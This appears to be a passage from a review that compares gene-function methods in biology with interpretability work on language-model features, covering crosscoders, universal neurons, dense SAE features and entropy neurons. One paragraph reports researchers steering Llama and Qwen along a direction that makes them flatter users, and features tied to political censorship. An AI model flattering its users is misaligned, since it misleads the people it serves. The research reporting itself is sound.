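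The comparison between the two groups is less clear-cut than their names suggest. In the ReLU SAE, the selection method picked 12,900 features for the country task, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. Hoang and colleagues also tested only one layer of one model, at a single position in each prompt. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a missing output direction as evidence that a feature has no role.

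### How often trigger and effect differ

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes a feature's trigger, its effect, and the relation between them. The system, DAFI, proposes all three descriptions, tests them, and revises the ones that fail for up to ten rounds. It has a separate score for each:

- **Input score.** A language model writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. If a is the share of the former that activate it and b is the share of the latter that don't, the score is 2ab/(a + b). A description passes only if both a and b are at least 0.8.
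- **Output score.** DAFI amplifies the feature in contexts where it is already active and lists the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. The score is the share of the total rise that fits the description, minus a penalty for falling tokens that also fit it. It must be at least 0.5.
- **Functional score.** A language model judges from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the stated relation between trigger and effect. It must give at least 4.

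Suppose a feature raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 units of increase and scores 0.83. "Words for describing animals" covers the same 5 units but also includes "fierce", which the feature lowers by 1, so it loses 1/6 and scores 0.67. This penalty discourages descriptions so broad that they fit almost anything.

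Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and 215 got passing descriptions of both trigger and effect. They then sorted these 215 by how the two descriptions are related.

| Relation | Share of features | Example trigger | Example effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | Promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks" |
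| Shift: different concepts with a supported connection | 63.7% | Tourism | Promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" |
| Break: no established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | Promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

The trigger and effect differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features. This does not mean that most labels based on activating text are badly wrong, because a researcher who knew only that a feature responds to tourism could reasonably guess that it promotes holiday destinations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had sorted 100 features with a different method and found that the descriptions of trigger and effect were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the two descriptions differed in scope or complemented each other. Both studies suggest that partial mismatches are common and complete ones are much rarer, at least among features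 whose triggers and effects researchers can describe well.

The exact percentages depend heavily on language models' judgements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the descriptions, revised them and did most of the scoring. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the judgements on the same evidence, its pass decisions matched the original ones in 87% of cases for the output score and 80% for the functional score. Two authors also rated 40 features without seeing the scores. Their pass decisions on the functional description matched DAFI's for 95% and 92.5% of the features. But when they sorted the same features into Equivalent, Shift and Break, they agreed with each other on only 70%. It is evidently hard to tell a narrow difference from the same concept, and the headline figure of 70.7% depends on that distinction.

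DAFI's revisions may also make complete mismatches look rarer than they are. The agent keeps revising until the functional score passes or it runs out of rounds, and this process favors contexts and wordings in which trigger and effect seem connected. The share of features that passed all three tests rose from 8% before revision to 80% after it. Many of the revised descriptions are probably better, but a model that searches for a plausible connection can often find one. A stricter test would use the finished description, without further revision, to predict the feature's effect in new contexts.

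Liu and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help in practice with choosing features for steering. On 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, features chosen with DAFI's help did 23% better than an unfiltered set, across different numbers of retained features. Using Arad and colleagues' output score gave no improvement in the same test. The two studies used different models, judges and steering strengths, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that the output score's benefit may not carry over to other settings.

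### What a better profile would measure

The network studies suggest several ways to make effect profiles more informative, though none combines them all. A profile should come from contexts where the feature is active, and should keep results for different contexts separate before averaging them. It should also include entries defined by their role in the prompt. For a copying feature, "change in the logit of the word to be copied" would be −2 in all three prompts of the example above, although the changes for individual words look unrelated. Other such entries could track the previous token, the model's original top choice, and words that already occur in the prompt.

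Researchers would still have to choose these entries, and a poor choice could hide the pattern again. Recording the changes in later features as well as in the logits can help guard against this. The mitochondrial genes were useful because they were close to the damage and responded specifically to it. In a network, features a few layers downstream might be useful for the same reason, since the effects may be orderly there and scatter only by the time they reach the output. Hoang and colleagues likewise propose repeating their analysis layer by layer.

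Collecting the profiles would take much less computation than testing pairs of features for compensation. With 65,536 features and 64 contexts per feature, a researcher needs about 4.2 million ablations, which take 70 minutes at 1,000 a second. The researcher can then compare every pair of profiles without running the model again. Perturb-seq has the same advantage. Replogle and colleagues point out that the cost of the experiments grows in proportion to the number of genes, while the number of possible comparisons grows with its square.

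The greater difficulty is that few features have known functions. C7orf26 was easy to place because biologists already knew which complex INTS10, INTS13 and INTS14 belonged to. Most SAE features are labeled only by what triggers them, so a cluster of features with similar effect profiles might contain none whose role has been tested. Researchers could start with the few circuits already worked out in detail and check whether effect profiles group their members together, as they did for known protein complexes. If they do, an unknown feature that falls into one of these groups would have a specific predicted role, which researchers could test by intervening on that circuit.

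## Comparing species and comparing models

Biologists often get their first clue to a human gene's function from another species, because yeast, flies and mice are easier to experiment on than humans. The equivalent for neural networks would be to work out what a component does in one model and carry the label over to others, so researchers don't have to start again with every new model.

### Orthologs and paralogs

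Two genes are homologous if they descend from the same ancestral gene. When one species splits into two, each inherits a copy of the gene, and these copies are orthologs. When a mistake in copying DNA duplicates a gene within one genome, the two copies are paralogs. Humans and dogs each have two orexin receptors. The second receptors of the two species are orthologs. The first and second receptors are paralogs, because they arose from a duplication before the two species split. The difference matters for narcolepsy, since dogs that lack only the second receptor have the disorder even though the first one still works.

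To label an unknown protein, biologists search databases for proteins with a similar sequence and borrow the label of a close match. Many proteins count as known because of this method. Wood and colleagues count 82% of budding yeast proteins as having an assigned role, and their count includes roles inferred from orthologs in other species. Sequence similarity is better evidence for a protein's chemical activity than for its role in the organism. It can show that a protein is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. Wood and colleagues point out that this is not very informative until biologists also know, for example, that cells without the protein fail to divide their nuclei properly.

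Biologists long assumed that orthologs are the safer source of labels, because one copy of a duplicated gene can take on a new function while the other keeps the old one. In 2011 Nathan Nehrt, Matthew Hahn and colleagues tested this "ortholog conjecture" on human and mouse genes whose functions had experimental support. They found that paralogs were often the better guide, especially when both were in the same species. But the records they used may have been biased, because a laboratory that studies two related mouse genes tends to run the same experiments on both and describe the results in the same terms. Adrian Altenhoff, Christophe Dessimoz and colleagues corrected for several such biases in 2012 and found that orthologs were slightly more similar in function than paralogs.

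Hahn and others returned to the question in 2020 with data on more than 40,000 proteins. They concluded that it is still hard to say how functions evolve, but that orthologs and paralogs are about equally useful for predicting an unknown function. A borrowed label is a hypothesis to test, particularly since databases can copy a wrong label from one protein to the next.

### Conservation and phylogenetic profiles

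Comparing species can also show that a gene has a function without showing what that function is. Mutations accumulate freely in DNA that does nothing. If a gene has changed much less than expected over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has probably removed the harmful changes. In genes for proteins, some mutations leave the protein's amino acids unchanged, so they serve as a control for the mutations that alter it. If these silent mutations are common and mutations that alter the protein are rare, the protein probably matters to the organism.

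Wood and colleagues counted 676 fission yeast proteins with no known role, and 410 of them have orthologs beyond the yeast's close relatives. Only 18 of the 410 (4.4%) are essential under good growth conditions, compared with 29% of the proteins with a known or inferred role. Selection can preserve a gene that an organism needs only occasionally. Between 2016 and 2018, biologists found roles for 140 such conserved proteins, many of which involve responses to the environment, such as signalling and detoxification.

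In 1999 Matteo Pellegrini and colleagues introduced a method that uses the absence of genes as well as their presence. A protein's phylogenetic profile lists which species have a version of that protein. The table gives invented profiles for five bacteria, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Some bacteria swim with a flagellum, a rotating tail built from many different proteins.

| Protein | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 | Species 4 | Species 5 |
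|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown protein | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flagellum protein A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flagellum protein B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ribosome protein | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sugar-digesting enzyme | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The unknown protein has the same profile as flagellum protein A and differs from B in only one species, so it may be part of the flagellum too. Its sequence need not resemble either of theirs. The method works because once a species stops building flagella, mutations in any of the flagellum genes do no harm, and over time the species loses them all.

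Pellegrini and colleagues computed profiles for the 4,290 proteins of *E. coli* across 16 other genomes. They took one ribosomal protein and collected the proteins whose profiles matched its profile or differed from it in one genome. More than half of these had roles connected with the ribosome.

### Which models have a common ancestor?

When biologists borrow a label from another species, they rely on three premises:

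1. The two parts descend from the same part in a common ancestor.
2. Selection kept both parts because they were useful.
3. Parts that have remained similar do similar jobs.

The table applies these premises to four comparisons between models. A seed is the number that determines a network's random starting weights. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and a fine-tuned copy is a finished model that developers have trained further. The entries are inferences from how training works.

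| Models compared | Common ancestor | Kept because useful? | Similar parts, similar jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and data, different seeds | None | Plausible, since separate training runs produced the part | Unknown until tested |
| Different sizes or architectures | None | Plausible, and less likely to be a quirk of one design | Unknown until tested, and parts are harder to match |
| Checkpoints of one training run | An earlier checkpoint | Uncertain, since training can leave useless parts in place | Often, but roles can change |
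| A model and its fine-tuned copy | The original model | Uncertain, for the same reason | Usually, but fine-tuning can change a part |

Models trained independently have no common ancestor, so their similarities are examples of convergence. Birds and bats similarly evolved wings separately, and both use them to fly. A convergent similarity can be better evidence of usefulness than an inherited one, because related species may share a useless leftover from their common ancestor.

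Checkpoints and fine-tuned copies of a model certainly share an ancestor, but the persistence of a part is weaker evidence of function than it is in biology, because a useless weight can last through training while useless DNA gradually mutates. Weight decay may shrink the weight only slowly. At 0.001% per step, an unused weight keeps 37% of its original value after 100,000 steps.

A part can also persist while its role changes. Cammarata's neuron first detected the letters "iy" and later "do it yourself". Similarly, some bones in the mammalian ear descend from jaw bones in earlier animals.

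Two models may also share a feature just because they process the same text. Heap and colleagues found readable features even in randomised transformers, so a feature for the word "cat" could appear in every model, with closely matching activations, even if no later layer in any model used it.

Genes have paralogs because cells sometimes copy DNA by mistake, but ordinary training never copies a component. GPT-2's name mover heads and backup name mover heads do similar jobs without descending from a common head. However, some developers deliberately enlarge a model by duplicating its layers and training the copies further, and those copies do have a common ancestor.

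### Universal neurons

The simplest way to match neurons in two models is to run both models on the same text and correlate the activations. For neuron i in one model and neuron j in the other, the correlation is:

r = average of (aᵢ − mᵢ)(aⱼ − mⱼ) / (sᵢsⱼ)

Here a is a neuron's activation on a token, m is its mean and s is its standard deviation. If the two activations always rise and fall in proportion, r is 1.

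With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, the best match will have a fairly high correlation by chance. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore subtracted a baseline. They mixed the neurons in each layer of the other model at random and looked for the best match among these mixtures:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best r with a neuron − best r with a random mixture)

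Suppose a neuron's best matches in four other models have correlations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, and the best mixture in each model has a correlation of 0.2. The matches average 0.75, so the excess correlation is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they note that no threshold is principled.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared five versions of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random seeds, by running them on the same 100 million tokens. In the reference version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had clear triggers, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. Some also had clear effects, such as one that made the model less likely to write a number between 1700 and 2050.

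The models may have more than 1 to 4% of their computation in common. If each model spreads a concept over several neurons in its own way, no single neuron will have a close match. Neurons match better than the baseline's random mixtures do, but those mixtures come from trained models, so they can't show how much of the agreement would arise from the text without any training. Researchers could find out by running the same comparison on untrained models.

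In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed neurons through training in five versions of GPT-2 small. About 4.7% were universal after 100,000 steps and 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

### Induction heads

Independent training runs can also converge on the same circuit. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Dursley" holds a record that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses that record to attend to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to output it next.

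In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in transformers of many sizes, as long as the models had at least two layers. The heads formed abruptly, early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

Researchers can identify an induction head without matching it to a head in another model. They give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, they measure how strongly the head attends from each token to the one that came after it in the first copy. The label is based on what the head does in that model, so it doesn't rely on common ancestry.

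Models can reach similar results by different routes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how four models trained from different seeds respond to different patterns of tokens. The finished maps look much alike, and all four include a distinct region for spacing. As this region developed, some tokens separated from the main body of the map in two of the models, but not in the other two.

### Two SAEs for the same model

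Many studies of how well features recur involve only one language model. Researchers train several SAEs on its activity from different seeds, which is like asking several anatomists to draw the same animal. A feature that appears in only one of these SAEs is therefore not evidence that language models differ.

SAEs for the same model write to the same space, so researchers can compare the directions of their features by cosine similarity:

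cosine similarity = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

Here d and d′ are the directions of one feature from each SAE. Comparing them directly would be meaningless for two independently trained models, because the first number in one model's residual stream has no particular relation to the first number in the other's.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

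Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 on detection, but the closest feature in the other SAE was unrelated. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, an average of about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the others. If a second SAE for the same model would lack a given feature more than half the time, its absence from another model's SAE is very weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

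Researchers can estimate this risk for each feature by training many SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses 96 of them on one layer of GPT-2 and calculates:

reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a similar feature) / 95

About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features lie in much the same region of the activity space each time, so they are not simply noise. Different sets of features can cover the same region, just as one person can describe any position on a map by north and east and another by northeast and northwest.

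An experiment with artificial data confirmed that this can happen. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found nearly all of the 80 every time, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Similar directions also don't guarantee similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes a more direct test on two vision models. It ablates a feature and then, separately, its match from another SAE, and compares the resulting changes in the model's output, Δ and Δ′:

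output error = (sum of ‖Δ′ − Δ‖²) / (sum of ‖Δ‖²)

The sums run over many images, and a pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match with the same effect at half the strength only just passes. The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. When the experimenter shuffled the matches among the trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

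In the setting with the lowest share, 208 of 512 pairs with high similarity in both decoder and encoder failed the test. The reason is often that the two features are active in different places or to different degrees. The mismatch between what they add to the activity is:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

In this formula, c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the activations over all the tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and the strengths are equal (c = r = 1) but ρ is only 0.8, the layer error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.25. This limit correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs, so researchers can use it to screen matches with little compute before testing the most important ones by ablation.

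### Crosscoders

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder does this by giving each feature a single activation and a separate direction in each model. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use the standard form, which for models A and B is:

f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + e)

x̂_A = b_A + f₁d₁ᴬ + … + fₙdₙᴬ

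x̂_B = b_B + f₁d₁ᴮ + … + fₙdₙᴮ

Training reduces the reconstruction errors for both models, plus a penalty of fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) for each feature i. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the directions can have different lengths, which show how much the feature contributes to each model:

relative decoder norm = ‖dᴮ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

If the lengths are 1 and 1, the result is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If they are 0.2 in A and 1.8 in B, the result is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to B.

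The method can misclassify exclusive features as shared, and vice versa. A shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so training favours shared features over exclusive ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) finds that the standard version overestimates how much two models share when their activity differs substantially. The penalty can also shrink a feature's direction in one model more than in the other, which makes a shared feature look exclusive. *ChronoLens* (2026) therefore adds a negative control, a null crosscoder with the same data and settings. Its test for whether the real crosscoder has separated its conditions is that it must find at least twice as many exclusive features as the null one.

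In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) addressed the bias towards shared features by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but also produced more false positives. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which have different architectures and divide text into tokens differently. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A feature exclusive to Llama made it assert American superiority.

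The researchers also tested whether shared features could be used to change both models' behaviour in the same way. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen. Adding the result to Qwen's activity made it flatter users in a similar way. The original direction was not close to any single feature in the dictionary, so the crosscoder had not just memorised it.

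Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints by measuring when each feature matters, instead of only when it is present. They estimated how much ablating a feature would harm the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, then divided each checkpoint's effect by the total across checkpoints. The table gives some results for Pythia 1B after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

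| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The feature for "man" had almost no effect at the middle checkpoint and then mattered again, so a feature's role at one checkpoint does not reliably predict its role at the next. Fine-tuning changes inherited features too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a crosscoder to sort shared features into those that fine-tuning preserves, strengthens, weakens or points in a new direction.

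### Same trigger, different effect

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested how far labels carry over between independently trained models. They built one dictionary of 32,768 features for four small language models from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and training requires the features found in one model to help reconstruct the activity of the others. After training, researchers can use the dictionary with any of the models alone.

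To compare what activates the features, they labelled 90 features separately in each of the four models, without seeing the other models' labels. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the features. The rate for the whole dictionary is probably lower, because they chose these features partly for how well their activations correlated across models.

The effects agreed much less. Ognev and colleagues amplified each of 280 features in every model and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. This is an underestimate, because translations don't count as overlap. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted English words in one model and their Chinese equivalents in another. But the gap also appeared when they steered the models. Features for broad topics often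 worked in several models, while features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, worked in none.

When researchers move to another model, they can often keep the label for what triggers a feature, but they need to test the feature's effect again. Biologists face the same problem when they borrow a label from another species, since a protein can keep its chemical activity while its role in the organism changes.

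Ognev and colleagues also considered whether the features match only because of the text used to train the dictionary. On Wikipedia, which was not used to train the dictionary, the median correlation between models was still 0.72, compared with about 0.8 on the original text. They conclude that the shared features come from the models, not the dictionary's training text. But the language models were trained on huge collections of web text that probably overlap, and this test does not rule out that overlap as the reason they share features.

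The same circuit can appear in different models because of a pattern in their training data. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features in two models trained on records of gene activity in single cells and recorded which later features changed. Connections between 1,142 pairs of biological topics appeared in both models, 10.6 times as many as expected by chance. Yet when researchers silence genes in real cells, the models predict the direction of the resulting change only 56.4% of the time. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. The shared connections are part of how both models compute, but they are poor evidence about how cells work.

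### Whether shared parts matter more

If convergence is a sign of usefulness, removing shared parts should do more damage than removing others. Three studies provide some evidence of this, though each comparison has a weakness.

- **Neurons shared by model seeds.** Nandan and colleagues found that ablating universal neurons changed GPT-2's predictions much more than ablating non-universal ones. They describe the second group as all the other neurons, but those make up about 95% of the total, and removing them should ruin the model. If they used a smaller control group, the result depends on its size, which they do not give. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, which would make their removal more damaging whether or not other models share them.
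- **Features shared by SAE seeds.** *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares removing some number of stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, to allow for the fact that unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable ones still harmed predictions much more. But stable features are also more likely to have very high activations, and the comparison concerns recurrence in SAEs for one model, not in different models.
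- **Features shared by model families.** Ognev and colleagues found that removing the features that only one model used regularly hardly affected the reconstruction of its activity, while removing those that all four used made the reconstruction worse than guessing the average. The second group was more than nine times as large, however, and the test did not measure the model's predictions.

A fairer test would compare equal numbers of shared and unshared features, matched for how often they are active and how strongly they contribute, and would ablate them where they are active. Until such a test is done, it is reasonable to study shared features first, but being shared is not enough to show that a feature has a role.

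### Presence and absence across models

In principle, researchers could give each feature a profile of the models in which it appears, as Pellegrini and colleagues did for proteins. The main obstacle is the small number of models. Five models allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of presence and absence, so 65,536 features would average 2,048 per pattern. Giving every feature a different pattern would take at least 16 models, because 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and with 16 each possible pattern would have to occur exactly once. Related features can be grouped without a unique pattern for each, but this still takes far more patterns than five models can provide.

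Real patterns are much less evenly spread. In the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues built, all four models regularly used about 79% of the features that at least one model used regularly. These features all have the same profile, so profiling cannot separate them. The training method encourages sharing, but separate SAEs have the opposite problem, since each misses many features that its model may well have. Errors also add up. If each entry in a 16-model profile has a 95% chance of being correct, the whole profile has only a 44% chance of being correct.

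Adding fine-tuned copies of one model would add columns but no independent evidence, just as ten species of mouse would add little to a comparison that already includes one. Independent models also lack the process that makes profiles informative in biology. A bacterium that loses its flagellum gradually loses all the genes for it, but a model that never learned a skill has no features for that skill to lose. Those features might still be missing together, for instance in models trained on text without computer code, but these models would also lack the features for unrelated programming tasks.

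A single training run can supply hundreds of checkpoints, which offer a different kind of profile. Features that start to matter at the same time might belong to the same circuit. But Pythia 1B went from chance to over 90% accuracy on subject–verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, while also learning much else. Many unrelated features probably appeared together, so researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints to separate them, then ablations to find out which features depend on each other.

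## Three cases where unknown components were given functions

Researchers rarely establish a component's function with a single test. In three well-documented cases, the components first looked like errors or seemed useless, and researchers needed several kinds of evidence to propose a role. Dense SAE features are the most recent case, and more than half of them still have no known role. The work on entropy neurons and negative attention heads dates from 2022 to 2024, so other groups have had time to test its conclusions.

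### Dense features

Many SAEs have some dense features, which are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. They are seldom easy to label from the text that activates them. Some researchers suspected that they were a side effect of training and tried to remove them with extra penalties. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*.

They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activity, and trained a new SAE on what remained. If dense features were only a side effect of training, the new SAE should have developed them again along other directions, but it developed hardly any. As a control, they removed the directions of the same number of non-dense features instead, and the SAE trained on what remained had far more dense features. The results were similar for two dictionary sizes.

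This test showed that dense features reflect something in the model's activity, at least in this layer, but not that later layers use that activity.

Sun and colleagues then compared the features' weights and found that dense features tend to come in antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. For two features i and j, they calculated:

pair score = cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

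If the two similarities are −0.95 and −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, but the SAEs had no such duplicates. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9.

Because SAE activations can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that the model stores as positive or negative values along one line. A researcher should therefore label the two features together, and ablating only one will miss the tokens where the other is active.

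To find out what the features represent, the team sorted them into six classes, each with its own test.

| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the activity along the feature's direction and the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | How often steering towards one feature of a pair moves the model's continuation towards that feature's topic | More than 75% of the changes |
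| Nullspace | Share of the encoder's length in the ten directions that affect the logits least | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | First letters of the 100 tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most | At least 90% the same |
| Meaningful-word | How well a token's part of speech predicts whether the feature is active, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the direction along which the activity varies most | Above 0.75 |

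The tests for position and for meaningful words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) concern only what activates a feature. For one paragraph feature, the team also added line breaks that did not start a new paragraph. The feature did not respond to them, so it seems to track paragraphs rather than the line-break character.

The alphabet test uses only a feature's effect on the next token, which the team calculated from the weights, as in VocabProj. In layer 25, 114 features passed. Of these, 21 were dense, which is 20% of the layer's dense features. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. These features concern the first letter of the next token, while the "starts with S" feature that Chanin and colleagues studied concerns the current one.

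Context-binding features are active over long stretches of text, but their apparent meaning changes from one passage to another. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each feature in a pair and had a language model judge which feature's topic the continuation resembled. For eleven of the best-performing pairs, the judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with activating text from the same passage, and 53 to 80% unclear when the activating text came from other passages.

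The team suggests that these features mark the current topic, whatever it is. This would make them similar to Hoang and colleagues' pointer-like features. The experiment can't rule out that the features instead have a constant but abstract meaning that the judge failed to recognise.

The other two classes describe a feature's direction but don't yet give it a function. Features that match the first principal component help reconstruct much of the variation in activity, but nobody knows what the model does with that variation. Nullspace features make up about 40% of the dense features in layer 25. Ablating some of them changed the model's confidence in its predictions, but ablating others had almost no effect.

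Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features across the layers. Some of the rest may be mixtures of several sparse features. An SAE may also divide dense activity arbitrarily, because its penalty on active features does little to distinguish between divisions whose features are all active most of the time. For example, the features that track sentences and paragraphs are hard to tell apart.

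Whether a feature counts as dense also depends on the text used to measure it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for features that are active on more than 10% of tokens in one language and specific to that language. Such a feature could be dense in French text but rare in a collection of many languages.

### Entropy neurons

The test for the nullspace class comes from earlier work on neurons in the last layer of GPT-2. In 2023 Katz and Belinkov noticed that some of these neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and reported that raising their activation had an unusually large effect on the output's entropy, which is higher when the model is less confident and spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Nobody knew how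 the neurons changed entropy, or whether they did so on ordinary text.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argued that the neurons must be useful because weight decay would otherwise have shrunk their large weights. Large weights, like the conservation of a gene, suggest that a part matters but don't show what it does.

The team selected six neurons in GPT-2 small with large weights and a nearly uniform direct effect on all logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if these neurons mattered, they probably acted in some other way. The most likely intermediate step was the final normalisation, whose divisor depends on the length of the residual stream vector. To test this, they ablated each neuron twice:

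total effect = average change in loss when normalisation responds to the ablation

direct effect = average change in loss when the divisor stays at its normal value

The researchers set each neuron to its mean activation and measured the size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, sometimes only a small fraction of it. The entropy neurons therefore act mainly by changing the divisor.

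This test established the route by which the neurons act, and the weights show how a neuron can change the divisor without favouring any token. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. The unembedding, the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, has a near-null space of about a dozen directions, and changes along them have almost no direct effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, so they make the residual stream vector longer with little direct effect on the logits.

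In an invented example, the vector has length 3 and a neuron adds a vector of length 4 in a perpendicular direction that the unembedding ignores. The new length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so normalisation shrinks all the logits to three fifths of their previous size.

| Next token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 5 | 0.918 | 3 | 0.786 |
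| "dog" | 2.5 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 0.175 |
| "car" | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.039 |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident. If a researcher ablates the neuron while holding the divisor at 5, the logits remain 3, 1.5 and 0, and the neuron appears to do nothing.

Normalisation is a mediator here, an intermediate step through which one thing affects another. Geneticists similarly block suspected intermediate steps to work out the order of genes in a pathway. *A systematic genetic screen for genes involved in sensing inorganic phosphate availability* describes 380 yeast genes whose deletion weakened the cells' response to a phosphate shortage. To find which of these genes act through a known gene, *PHO80*, the researchers made double mutants in which *PHO80* was also impaired. If a double mutant responded like a strain with only *PHO80* impaired, the other deletion had no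 added effect, so the deleted gene probably acts upstream of *PHO80*.

The genetic test is harder to interpret. In the yeast experiment, the gene whose mutant trait persists in the double mutant is the downstream one. But *The combination of the functionalities of feedback circuits* explains that it is the upstream one if both single mutants are abnormal under the same condition. *From Classical Genetics to Quantitative Genetics to Systems Biology* adds that a mutation's effect may be visible only when the pathway's signal is in a particular state. In a neural network, the architecture already gives the order of the steps. Researchers can also hold the mediator at its normal value instead of damaging it, so the test measures only how much of the effect passes through it.

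Stolfo and colleagues tested what the neurons do on ordinary text by limiting one of the strongest, neuron 2378, to its mean activation. With the neuron working normally, the model did slightly worse on tokens it predicted correctly but avoided some very large losses when it was confidently wrong, a pattern they describe as hedging.

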